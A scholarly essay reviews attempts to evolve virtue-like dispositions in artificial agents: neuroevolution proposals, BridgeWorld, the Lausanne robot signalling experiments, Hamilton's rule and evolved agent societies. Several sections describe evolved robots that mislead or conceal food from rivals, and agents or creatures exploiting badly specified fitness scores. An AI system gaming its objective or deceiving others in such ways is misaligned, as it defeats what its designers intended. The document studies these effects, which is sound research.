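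Howard and Muntean had a precedent in the work of the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained neural networks on short cases of the form "X killed Y in such-and-such circumstances" and then had them judge new cases. The networks did this without exceptionless principles, although Guarini concluded that reclassifying cases needs some principles that merely contribute to a verdict. Howard and Muntean wanted to train a population of networks on moral data, rather than a single network, and then use an evolutionary algorithm to change the networks' weights, wiring and even learning rules. A fitness score would determine which networks survived, and the researcher could add further conditions, such as simplicity, speed or a limit on hidden layers. The result would be an agent with "a minimal and optimal set of virtues" that solves enough problems well.

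### Why they call the traits virtues

The argument for this reading rests on moral functionalism, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended in 1995. According to functionalists, something counts as courage or fairness because of its role, meaning the circumstances that call for it and the conduct it leads to. Jackson and Pettit also held that two situations alike in every descriptive respect must be alike morally. If that is right, moral verdicts depend on the facts in some regular way, and a network given descriptions of the facts might learn how.

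Howard and Muntean also draw on the philosopher Julia Annas, who holds that people acquire virtues much as they acquire practical skills, by practising intelligently until the right response comes readily. A network also improves with exposure to cases, without anyone giving it a rule to follow. This suits moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't consist in applying general principles. A stable trait of the network that shapes its response to new cases would then play the role of a virtue.

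The analogy is fair but limited, and Howard and Muntean themselves called their analogies between human and artificial cognition "incomplete and idealized". One weakness is the step from judging to acting. Their agent learns to classify the conduct of others as right, wrong or neutral. But a person who reliably recognises cowardice and still runs away is not courageous. To count as a virtue, the trait would have to govern what the agent does.

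It also matters why the agent acts. Aristotle's virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and a functionalist has to hope that reasons will show up in the pattern of responses. Howard and Muntean accept that an agent should be able to justify its actions by reconstructing its decisions, but allow that the justification may be an after-the-fact rationalisation.

### The lifeboat example and what they ran

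The illustration comes from a 1974 essay in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued against generous aid by comparing rich nations to lifeboats. Fifty people sit in a boat with room for sixty, while a hundred others swim nearby. Howard and Muntean drew on it for cases in which an actor decides whom to save.

A simple record in this style might contain the boat's capacity, the number already aboard, the number in the water and the number the actor lets in, followed by a verdict. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, a separate group of inputs, written Ψ, flags suspect motives, marking cases where the actor took a bribe or wanted to save a particular person to get passengers' possessions. A rule-based component can hold the constraints among the inputs, and the agent has no options in situations that are factually impossible.

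The motive inputs are a sensible addition. Two actors may both pull the same swimmer aboard, one out of pity and the other for her jewellery, and a network without these inputs would have to judge them alike. But someone had to anticipate bribery and provide an input for it. No network could detect a corrupt motive that nobody had listed, such as rescuing someone to win her vote, however long the population evolved.

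Howard and Muntean's experiments covered less than their model. Their chapter only briefly assesses the lifeboat example and an extension to NEAT, and its reported results concern networks that learned to pick out anomalies in moral data. They offered their code and data on request. There is no published run in which a population evolves a set of virtues and then acts on them.

### Stenseke's objections

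The most detailed criticism comes from Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University who shares the hope of building virtuous machines. In *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021), he argued that the proposal is infeasible in practice. If weights, learning rules and wiring can all change without limit, the search has infinitely many dimensions, and he thought it would in effect need infinite computing power. He doubted that excellent moral agents would emerge even then. A year later he repeated the criticism and added that the definition of fitness is ambiguous, crucial implementation details are missing and the experimental results are fragmentary. He also found it unclear what the agents would do in a moral situation beyond classifying it.

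The argument about infinite search seems too strong. An evolutionary algorithm can find useful solutions without searching the whole space, and NEAT handles open-ended wiring by starting with small networks and adding structure gradually. Stenseke grants that such methods have given promising results in well-defined environments.

His point about fitness is much harder to answer. Suppose one network agrees with the human verdicts on 95 lifeboat cases out of 100 and has 30 connections, while another agrees on 90 and has five. Calling the goal a minimal and optimal set of virtues does not settle which network is better, and an algorithm cannot select between them until somebody does. The designer also has to decide whose verdicts to count, and whether a wrong verdict about drowning matters more than a wrong verdict about seating. The available code helps anyone who wants to repeat the experiment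 on anomalies, but the model still lacks a definition of fitness.

### Virtues on a dangerous island

Stenseke then built his own agents and, in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022), placed a hundred of them in a simulated world called BridgeWorld. The agents live on a central island without food. Four bridges lead to outer islands, and food grows on one of these at a time, moving every fourth day. Each day an agent crosses a bridge, collects food if it has chosen the right island, returns and eats. Food provides 1.25 units of energy, and each day uses 1 unit. On one crossing in ten, the agent falls into the water and drowns unless another agent that crossed the same bridge that day rescues it.

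The agents can ask one another where the food is, call for help and beg. How they respond depends on three virtues, each a number between −1 and +1. An agent with honesty above 0 tells the truth about where the food is if it knows, and one with honesty below 0 lies. An agent with generosity above 0 gives food to a beggar. An agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and +1. The stronger the current, the more likely both agents are to die.

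Stenseke models each virtue on Aristotle's golden mean, so that courage lies between cowardice at −1 and recklessness at +1. The rules of the world make this exactly right for courage. Suppose every agent has the same courage *c*. Someone attempts a rescue in a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of falls. Those attempts fail with an average probability of (1 + *c*)/4 and then cost two lives, while a fall that everyone ignores costs one. The average number of deaths per fall is therefore

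(1 + *c*)²/4 + (1 − *c*)/2 = (3 + *c*²)/4

which is smallest at *c* = 0, where a fall costs three-quarters of a life. Complete cowards and complete daredevils both lose one life per fall. Honesty has no such midpoint, since truthful directions to food are simply better for the group, and Stenseke concedes that some values may not fit the scheme.

Each agent learns during its life and keeps a running total of its flourishing, which Stenseke calls eudaimonia, after Aristotle. He tried three definitions of flourishing. Under the first, agents are selfish, so they gain when they ignore calls for help and lose when they give or rescue. Under the second, agents gain from the praise of others and lose from their blame. The third mixes selfish and selfless rewards. Learning strengthens the corresponding virtue value by a step of 0.1 when a response raises the total, and weakens it when a response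 lowers the total. In some runs, an agent can also copy all the virtues of another agent that has the same definition of flourishing and a higher total.

Evolution also plays a minor role. When an agent dies, the simulation replaces it with a new one whose virtues are the averages of two randomly chosen agents' virtues or, in 5 per cent of cases, random. The simulation uses no explicit score to select these parents, but agents that die early have fewer chances to become parents. Stenseke ran each of seven conditions ten times, for 1,000 simulated days per run.

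| Agents | Mean death rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, only death and replacement | 2.452 | 0.508 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 |
| Selfish, copying exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 0.042 |
| Praise and blame, copying exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.843 | 0.033 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed, copying exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 |

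Stenseke's graphs show deaths per day divided by five, and the table seems to use the same scale. About ten agents fall into the water every day, so a population without rescuers must lose about ten a day to drowning alone. The table's 3.037 is too low to be a daily total for such a population, but multiplied by five it is roughly fifteen. If the table does use this scale, the best populations lost about nine agents a day. Even ideal courage would leave seven or eight drownings a day, so they had little room to improve.

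The mixed reward did best and the selfish one worst. Agents that sought praise did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, which surprised Stenseke. He suggested that praise encourages agents to attempt reckless rescues and give away more than they can spare. Where only evolution operated, the population became less self-sacrificing, because the most self-sacrificing agents died before they could be chosen as parents. In one illustrated run, average courage ended at −0.45 and average generosity at −0.28.

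BridgeWorld meets several of the objections Stenseke had raised. He gives the rules, the settings and the learning procedure, and his agents act as well as judge. But he did this by making the search tiny. Each virtue is one number with one kind of input, so two virtues can never conflict, as honesty and compassion often do among people. Moral behaviour enters mostly through his own definition of flourishing. He acknowledges that the death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that ignores fairness and freedom, and that in real life nobody may be able to measure it. The experiment is good evidence that simple virtue-like dispositions can solve a cooperation problem. It provides little evidence about whether evolution would find them, since the condition that relied on evolution alone produced timid, stingy agents.

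### What happened to the idea

Later work on artificial virtue has tended not to use evolution. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) credit Stenseke with showing that virtuous agents can be implemented, but they propose reinforcement learning, in which a single agent improves by trial and error. They would train it in role-playing games full of moral choices. Their main example is *Papers, Please*. The player is an immigration officer who must feed a family on a salary that depends on correct decisions, and who can take bribes or let in people with the wrong documents. The ethical stakes become clear only as the story develops. They also want methods that make the agent's decisions interpretable, because acting for the right reasons is part of virtue.

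Few researchers have used neuroevolution to produce moral dispositions, and 2025 and 2026 seem to have added little work. One recent simulation tested agents evolved with NEAT, a language-model agent and one other kind of learner in survival scenarios that became more dangerous after every 500. The best scores among the evolved agents rose. However, as the scenarios became harder, the agents misjudged risks more often and behaved less ethically, and a NEAT genome's fitness did not correlate with its ethics. Robots evolved to signal or share food belong to a separate and richer line of work, whose experimenters were mostly studying biological questions.

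### Three genomes with the same score

Even if someone answered all of Stenseke's objections, with a precise fitness score, a tiny network and every detail public, selection could still fail to determine which disposition evolves. A network with two weights is enough to show why.

Let *d* be 1 if another agent is in distress and 0 if it is not, and let *g* be 1 if that agent belongs to the network's own group and 0 if it does not. The network helps whenever

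w₁*d* + w₂*g* > 1.

In training, the two facts always coincide. The experimenter might simulate a village where the agent meets its own people when they need something and outsiders only when they pass by in good health. She awards a point for helping in the first kind of encounter and a point for not helping in the second. We can now compare three genomes, written (w₁, w₂).

| Genome | Distressed group member | Contented stranger | Distressed stranger | Contented group member |
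|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5, helps | 0, does not | 1.5, helps | 0, does not |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5, helps | 0, does not | 0, does not | 1.5, helps |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2, helps | 0, does not | 0.6, does not | 0.6, does not |

Training includes only the first two situations, in which all three genomes behave identically, earn full marks and would look kind to a villager. But the first genome responds to distress, the second to membership, and the third only to distress and membership together. When a distressed stranger arrives, the first genome helps her and the other two do not.

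These three are not unusual. Every genome with w₁ + w₂ > 1 gets a perfect score, and any with w₁ above 1 helps distressed strangers. If the experimenter draws both weights at random between 0 and 2, seven-eighths of the genomes get a perfect score, and four-sevenths of those help a distressed stranger. Once selection has removed the other eighth, the remaining genomes all score equally, so chance mutations determine how strangers are treated, and two runs may well end differently. This source of variety is separate from the many equilibria of a repeated game, because it arises even when only one pattern of behaviour is rewarded.

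Mutation gives a small advantage to genomes with larger total weights, because their descendants are more likely to keep helping. If a mutation takes 0.3 from the larger weight of (1.5, 0), the total for a distressed villager is still 1.2, but the same loss from either weight of (0.6, 0.6) leaves 0.9 and the child stops helping. This advantage pushes up the sum of the weights without favouring distress over membership.

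Crossover shows that genomes with equal scores are not interchangeable. A child of (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) may inherit both large weights and help anyone who is either in distress or in the group. Or it may inherit both zeros and never help anybody, although both parents scored perfectly. NEAT would not put the parents in separate species, because they have the same wiring and their weights differ by an average of only 1.5. Stanley and Miikkulainen's usual setting multiplied that difference by 0.4, giving a distance of 0.6 against a threshold of 3. NEAT's species protect new wiring, so they can fail to separate networks that differ only in whom they help.

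Howard and Muntean's preference for simple networks helps a little. A penalty for complexity would remove the genome (0.6, 0.6), which needs two connections while the others need one. But it would not separate the genome that responds to distress from the one that responds to membership, because each needs one connection. Their moral data would have the same weakness if, say, every recorded praiseworthy rescue had saved a fellow countryman. The principle that situations alike in all their facts are alike morally guarantees at most that some correct function from facts to verdicts exists, not that a limited set of cases will single it out.

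Something similar seems to happen in BridgeWorld. A selfish agent neither gains nor loses by telling the truth about food, so its honesty can drift. When selfish agents copy a successful exemplar, they also copy its honesty or dishonesty. This may explain why the selfish condition had both the highest death rate and by far the widest spread between runs. But no BridgeWorld agent can neglect strangers in particular, because Stenseke gave the agents no input for group membership. Leaving out an input is an effective way to rule out a bad disposition, but a network that learns from rich data about people will usually infer group membership from that data.

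The obvious remedy is to train the networks in a world where distress and membership don't always occur together. If the experimenter adds distressed strangers and awards a point for helping them, only genomes with w₁ above 1 keep a perfect score. If she adds contented villagers and awards a point for leaving them alone, a perfect score also requires w₂ to be at or below 1. She has then built into the score the assumption that strangers count. If she had instead scored the food that each helper gathers, and strangers never returned a favour, the same encounters would have favoured networks that ignore strangers. Separating distress from membership allows selection to distinguish between the dispositions, but the score determines which one it favours.

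The designer also has to know which facts to vary independently in the training world. Ten yes-or-no features of a situation can combine in 1,024 ways, and a training world built from ordinary life will leave out most of them. If the network has only two weights, she can spot the problem in advance by reading the genome, but in a larger network she would have to test the agent in situations unlike those it evolved in.

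## When robots and digital organisms evolve to help, signal or deceive

The two-weight network showed in theory that the score and the training world determine whom an evolved agent helps. Between 2007 and 2011, biologists in Lausanne tested much the same idea experimentally. They evolved simulated robots with similar small neural networks, varying which robots lived together and whose success counted in selection. Robots in some populations guided one another to food, while those in others led one another away from it. The researchers wanted to understand animals rather than build moral machines, but their work is probably still the best evidence on how helpful and deceptive dispositions evolve in machines, because they ran many separate populations under each condition.

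### Hamilton's rule

Selection would seem to remove any tendency to help others at a cost to oneself, because helpers leave fewer offspring. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how such help, which biologists call altruism whatever the motive, can spread anyway. Relatives often carry the same genes, so a gene that makes its carriers help relatives can gain more copies through the relatives than it loses through the helpers. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is that help spreads when

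*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's genes than a random member of the population is. It is 1 between clones, 0.5 between full siblings and 0 between unrelated individuals.

Suppose a helper gives up one offspring so that another individual can have three more (*c* = 1, *b* = 3). Between full siblings, *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so help spreads. Between half-siblings, *r* is 0.25 and *rb* is 0.75, so help dies out. Help spreads only if *r* is above 1/3. Each act of help between half-siblings would still give the population a net gain of two offspring. Selection can therefore eliminate help that does more good than harm, even when good and harm are measured only in offspring.

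### Honest and misleading lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the differently coloured paper beneath them. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for the same time at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see, without directly lowering its score. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place.

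The network had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched on the light whenever its total was above zero. The genome set only the thirty weights. The inputs covered only red and blue light from four directions and recent contact with food or poison, so a robot could not recognise its relatives or remember which robots had misled it.

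Each population contained 100 colonies. In some populations, the ten robots in a colony were clones, and in others they were unrelated. The researchers selected parents in two ways. Under individual selection, they took the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000, regardless of colony. Under colony selection, they took every robot from the 20 best colonies. They ran 20 populations for each of the four combinations, for 500 generations, and compared them with populations whose blue lights they had disabled.

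| Colony members | Unit of selection | Signals that evolved | Food gathering compared with robots without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Honest, near the food or near the poison | Better |
| Clones | Individual | Honest, but weak near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony | Honest, but weak near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual | Misleading, away from the food | Worse |

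In 12 of the 20 populations of clones under colony selection, the robots lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food signal worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, probably because robots could keep signalling while they ate. But no population changed from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that began to light up at the food while its companions still fled from blue light would drive them away, so switching to the better system would first have lowered the colony's score.

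Four populations switched to the food signal, all in the treatments where the poison signal was weak and so easier to replace. Robots in those treatments lit up only about a fifth of the time when they detected poison, compared with 82 per cent among clones under colony selection.

Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations their companions were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots flashed at random in the early generations, and that most of the light came from the food because they gathered there. Robots that approached blue light would therefore have eaten more. Once most robots did so, a robot could have deceived its rivals by lighting up elsewhere, drawing them away from the food. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following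 it had become a disadvantage.

"Deceptive" here describes an effect on other robots. The robots' networks have no hidden units and keep only a fading trace of the last contact with food or poison, so they cannot represent what another robot believes or intend to change it.

Either change was enough to prevent the deception. If the robots were clones, a robot that misled its companions harmed copies of its own genome. If they were unrelated but selected by colony, misleading companions lowered the colony's score and with it the robot's own chance of reproducing. An engineer who wants honest robots could therefore give a whole team the same controller, or score the team together. But the robots never met members of another colony, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated outsiders.

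### Learning to keep quiet

Two years later, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the competitive case more closely. Their robots had a nearly identical controller, with 33 weights, and were unrelated and individually selected. At first, they made the robots flash randomly half the time. From the third generation on, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere because more robots were there.

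They measured how much the light revealed. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its view by the amount of blue light and noted which of them contained the food. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of time the food spent in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on, the uncertainty is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃ + *p*₄ log *p*₄)

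and the information is (*H*max − *H*)/*H*max, where *H*max is the uncertainty when all four shares are equal. The result is 0 if the light reveals nothing and 1 if the food always lies in the brightest quarter. If the shares were a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, it would be 0.125.

When Mitri and colleagues let the robots' use of light evolve, the information rose to 0.12 by generation 16, about the same as in that example. It then fell sharply until generation 46, because robots that stayed dark at the food attracted fewer competitors. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

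The light never stopped giving some information about where the food was. As it became a poorer guide, other robots followed it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up at the food, and selection against doing so weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time they were there. About a third of the robots moved away from blue light, and 36 per cent were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average. A single population in a single environment thus settled into a lasting mixture of robots that signalled food and robots that concealed it.

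Mitri and colleagues tested whether frequent mutations explained why robots kept emitting light at the food. Cutting mutation and crossover rates a hundredfold after generation 250 reduced how often robots lit up there from 12 to 8 per cent of the time. But the robots also became better foragers, so more of them were at the food, and their light still revealed about as much about its location.

Newspapers and magazines often described this work as robots learning to lie. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* begins with ten robots competing for food in a Swiss laboratory. Ten was the size of one group, and selection took place in a computer simulation of 1,000 robots per generation, over 500 generations and in 20 separate populations. National Geographic used the same headline, but it accurately described how the robots' responses varied. Most of these robots evolved to stay dark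 at the food, which is closer to keeping quiet than to lying. The 2007 experiment is a clearer case of misleading signals, which appeared in one of its four treatments. Floreano and colleagues also copied evolved genomes into physical robots in 2007 and saw the same behaviour. Mitri said at the time that her team did not claim its robots were the same as any animal.

### A numerical test of Hamilton's rule

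The experiments with lights compared only clones and strangers. To find the exact point at which altruism begins, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used a task whose costs and benefits they could set. Eight simulated robots pushed eight food items to a white wall. Whenever a robot delivered an item, one output of its network determined whether it kept a reward of *c* or gave it up so that the seven others shared a reward of *b* equally.

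The experimenters adjusted relatedness, *r*, by mixing clones. In a group with three robots of one type, three of another and two of a third, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick a helper and a companion. The two are clones in 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 of them, so *r* is 14/56 = 0.25. In a group with six of one type and one each of two others, *r* is 30/56, or about 0.54. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a robot that helps gives up 1 point, and copies of its genome gain an average of 0.75 points in the first group and about 1.6 in the second.

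The researchers tested five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. The robots came to share most of their food when *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and sharing almost disappeared when it was smaller. When the two were equal, neither sharing nor keeping had an advantage, so the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half. Individual populations drifted far from that average, and the variation between them was more than ten times as great as when *r* was above or below *c*/*b*.

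This is strong support for the rule, because the genomes did not meet some of its usual assumptions. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a general version of Hamilton's rule, which is always true, from an approximate version that assumes weak selection and a special version that needs other restrictive assumptions. When Waibel and colleagues tested mutations, more than 40 per cent changed a robot's performance by over a quarter, so selection was often far from weak. But they had designed the rewards so that a shared item was worth the same whoever else shared, whereas help in nature is often worth more, or less, when others help too. The experiment does not show how well the simple rule would work in those cases.

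Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe an earlier experiment from the group, in which robots pushed tokens around an arena. One robot could push a small token, but a large one needed at least two. A small token earned a point for the robot that pushed it, and a large token earned a point for all ten robots. When there were only large tokens, robots in all 20 populations evolved to push them together. When there were both, unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed the large ones even though this lowered their own scores. These results agree with Hamilton's rule, but the quantitative confirmation came from the 2011 food-sharing experiment, although Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, attributes it to the token experiment.

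### How points become offspring

In the food-sharing experiment, a robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score. Many other experimenters keep only the best performers. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, found that the selection method can determine whether cooperation evolves. They had individuals play a prisoner's dilemma, each against its own type with probability *r* and otherwise against a random member of the population.

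Suppose each player starts with 1 point, and a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. A cooperator then scores 3 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, while a defector scores 4 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector. If parents are chosen in proportion to their scores, cooperation spreads when relatedness, *r*, is greater than 1/3, as in Hamilton's rule.

Now suppose the experimenter keeps the top fifth and gives each survivor five offspring on average. When a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors, those that meet each other score 3, which puts them in the top fifth because almost every defector scores 1. A cooperator therefore leaves 5*r* offspring on average, so cooperation starts to spread once *r* is above 0.2. That includes *r* = 0.25, where it could not spread under proportional selection. But the population ends up mixed, because a rare defector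 among cooperators meets a cooperator three-quarters of the time, scores 4 when it does, and leaves 3.75 offspring on average.

If parents are chosen by rank instead, cooperation needs *r* above 1/2, however large the benefit. These results are consistent with Hamilton's rule, because its *b* and *c* refer to offspring rather than points. But an experimenter who sets the points and then picks a selection method out of habit may unknowingly change which disposition evolves. Floreano and colleagues kept the top fifth in their experiment with lights. This choice doesn't undermine their main contrast, because every method favours defection at *r* = 0 and cooperation at *r* = 1.

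### Help aimed at copies in Avida

In the computer world Avida, short programs copy themselves, sometimes with mutations, and compete for space. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) used Avida to test competing ways for altruists to choose whom to help. Some programs helped their kin, and others helped programs whose genomes were more similar to their own than one would expect even of kin. A third method used perfect knowledge of whether the recipient carried the gene for altruism. Biologists call such a gene a "green beard", after the idea of a gene that gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with the label. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026) concerns a green-beard gene in a living microbe.

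Selection always favoured the most accurate method available. Robert Pennock, one of the researchers, told MSUToday, in *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*, that populations that had been helping kin evolved to help genetically similar organisms instead. With the earlier numbers, a program that helps two siblings gives up 2, and on average one of them carries the gene, so the gene gets 3 back. A program that can recognise the carrier gives up only 1 for the same return.

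Pennock's team could give a whole population of programs a new sense and watch the effect, which is very hard to do with animals. The programs became better at spreading the gene for helping by withdrawing help from relatives that did not carry it. Hardly anyone would regard that as moral progress in a family, and it counts against the hope that evolved help will widen by itself.

### A society that evolved to steal

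Pieter Spronck and Berend Berendsen (2009) set out to study morality directly in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. They put 200 agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells where food kept appearing. Each agent had five to seven rules, such as one that applied when the closest agent was young and the agent itself was in poor health. Each rule led the agent to wander, forage, steal or share. Agents lost 10 units of health a round and died at zero. They needed 50 units to mate, and their children inherited a mixture of both parents' rules, sometimes with a mutation.

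Spronck and Berendsen added new features to the agents in turn and averaged 20 runs of 20,000 rounds for each version. The table shows what adult agents did in the last 5,000 rounds, as percentages of all actions. Wandering makes up the rest.

| Society | Foraging | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Family, with a parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
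| Family, 900 agents, stealing impossible | 82.1 | none | 15.5 |
| Memory of who gave and who stole | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Reputation, balance of gifts and thefts | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Reputation, one gift makes an agent friendly for life | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| Reputation, one theft makes an agent hostile for life | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

In the basic version, nearly half of all actions were thefts, and the society was stable. More plentiful food increased the proportion of thefts, so scarcity was not the cause.

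In the family version, newborn agents were too weak to survive without their parents, and parents could recognise their children. All 20 societies died out within 150 rounds, because parents did not share and thieves stole from the young. The researchers then gave parents an instinct to feed their children when no other rule applied. The societies survived, but sharing hardly evolved, because the instinct already kept the children fed. Next, the researchers removed the instinct, made stealing impossible and started with 900 agents. Societies survived in only 20 of 2,000 runs, and in those runs parents evolved to feed their children.

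Memory did little to encourage sharing, perhaps because agents lived for at most 100 rounds and moved about, so they rarely met the same partner often enough for memory to matter. A permanent good reputation produced a little sharing, but the variation between runs was larger than the average amount. A permanent bad reputation cut theft by more than half. Agents evolved rules for stealing from known thieves, so many thieves died before they could mate. The effect resembles punishment, although the rules include no goal of justice and the agents who robbed thieves simply gained health.

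Spronck and Berendsen concluded that ethical behaviour can evolve in a simple society under the right circumstances, and that every extension significantly reduced stealing. The claim about stealing is doubtful for the society with permanent good reputations. Its rate of theft was only eight points below the baseline, with a standard deviation of almost 20 between runs, so chance could explain the difference. The claim about ethical behaviour holds only with a lot of help from the designers, because substantial sharing appeared only after they had abolished theft, and then in one run out of a hundred. The experiment is better evidence that a population can thrive for a very long time while behaving selfishly.

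### What happens when the score is wrong

Stealing did well partly because of the numbers Spronck and Berendsen chose. A forager could collect at most 20 units of health from a cell, while a thief took 25 from its victim with no risk of resistance. Theft creates no health, so a society of only thieves would starve. But Spronck and Berendsen, like many artificial life researchers, used health as the measure of success. An agent's chance of reproducing depended on its own health, whatever its source, so evolution favoured the easiest way to gain it.

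Evolution exploits a bad fitness measure without foresight, because a mutation that raises the score spreads even if it does so in a way the designer never intended. Abilities that don't contribute to the score can also decay.

Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which predator robots chased prey robots and were scored on how quickly they caught them. After some generations, the predators almost always caught the prey before they could hit a wall. Mutations that damaged wall avoidance then barely lowered their scores, and the predators lost the ability to detect and avoid walls. A predator moved to an arena without prey would presumably have crashed.

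In work by Karl Sims, two simulated creatures competed for control of a cube, and evolution shaped their bodies as well as their networks. Some creatures evolved into two jointed segments, one so large and heavy that the opponent could not move it off the cube. This perfectly met the scoring rule, which measured only control of the cube. Whether it was a clever solution or a cheat depends on what Sims wanted the creatures to learn.

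Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, worry about the same process in physical robots that might one day reproduce. They imagine robots dismantling houses for stones or cutting up car tyres for rubber, because selection is "blind" to everything except success at the task. These examples are hypothetical, but the same mechanism made theft succeed on the grid.

A score can also fail by rewarding too little. Waibel and colleagues avoided setting *c* to zero because unrelated robots would then have gained nothing from their own deliveries. With no selection for foraging, many populations died out.

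Colony scoring, which ended the misleading lights without explicitly penalising them, is a partial remedy. It can discourage harms the designer has not thought of, as long as they fall on members of the group. But robots scored as a team might evolve to cooperate effectively in taking food from another team.

### From small worlds to larger ones

Most of these experiments ran in simulation, because hundreds of generations with real robots would take too long. Simulated robots can come to depend on features that the real world lacks, and then perform badly there. Floreano and Keller describe remedies such as scoring robots in varied environments, adding noise to the simulation, or occasionally testing the evolved controllers on real robots and correcting the simulator. These checks can show whether a robot still finds the food, but not whether its tendency to share tokens would carry over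 to situations where it could also break a promise or frighten someone.

The designers' choice of actions also limits these studies. The 2011 robots could keep a reward or share it, and Spronck and Berendsen's agents had four actions, so the designers fixed in advance what could count as generous or cruel. Spronck and Berendsen left out any action that harms both the agent and its society because they thought it would prevent societies from evolving. This is reasonable, but it means their study cannot show whether selection would have removed spite.

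No independent team seems to have repeated the Lausanne experiments exactly. The original researchers did return to the subject, and the University of Lausanne's *The evolution of communication in robots* lists a 2011 paper by Mitri, Floreano and Keller on how relatedness influences the reliability of signals. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) is the closest thing to a replication of the contrast between clones and strangers. In ten runs of 500 generations, robots paired with clones evolved to help at high rates, while robots paired with strangers foraged efficiently and helped very little. The strangers helped even less than robots that could not see their partners, so they were actively avoiding helping.

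Later work has mostly extended the experiments on signals. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), simulated robots evolved to provide information about where food was, somewhat as honeybees do with their dance. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) applies the idea of kin selection to robots that learn by copying one another, and notes that robots can lower their own chance of survival to help those they share information with. If that holds generally, kinship in a swarm could depend on whose software a robot has copied, and an engineer could change which robots count as kin by changing which ones communicate with each other.

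*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016) describes a simulation in which robots lived on an island and were not scored by a designer. At first they reproduced only by chance. After about five million time steps, they began to send signals that matched their north–south position, and they reproduced more successfully. The designers had not rewarded communication, but they had decided what it took to reproduce on the island, and signals spread because they helped with that.

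## How cooperative norms spread in simulated populations

The robots in the Lausanne experiments had to evolve skills as well as dispositions, since a robot must find food before it can share any. Evolutionary game theory leaves the skills out. A researcher lists a few strategies for a game, works out what each earns against the others, and follows how their shares of the population change. In these models, a cooperative norm is a cooperative strategy that most of the population follows. The models are simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly how many cooperators a population needs before cooperation can spread.

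### Replicator dynamics and tit-for-tat

The standard rule for how the shares change is the replicator equation. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ the average payoff of those players, and *f̄* the average payoff of the whole population. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and shrinks if its payoff is below it. The *x*ᵢ outside the brackets appears because every new player copies an existing one, so a strategy that nobody plays can never appear. The equation can describe children who inherit a strategy or people who imitate successful neighbours. Danielson classes Axelrod's evolutionary simulation of his tournament as a form of these dynamics.

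If the population changes in separate generations, each strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by *f*ᵢ/*f̄*, its payoff divided by the average payoff. A strategy that 10 per cent of players use, and that earns 12 when the average is 10, rises to 12 per cent. Its payoff then usually changes, because everyone meets a different mix of opponents.

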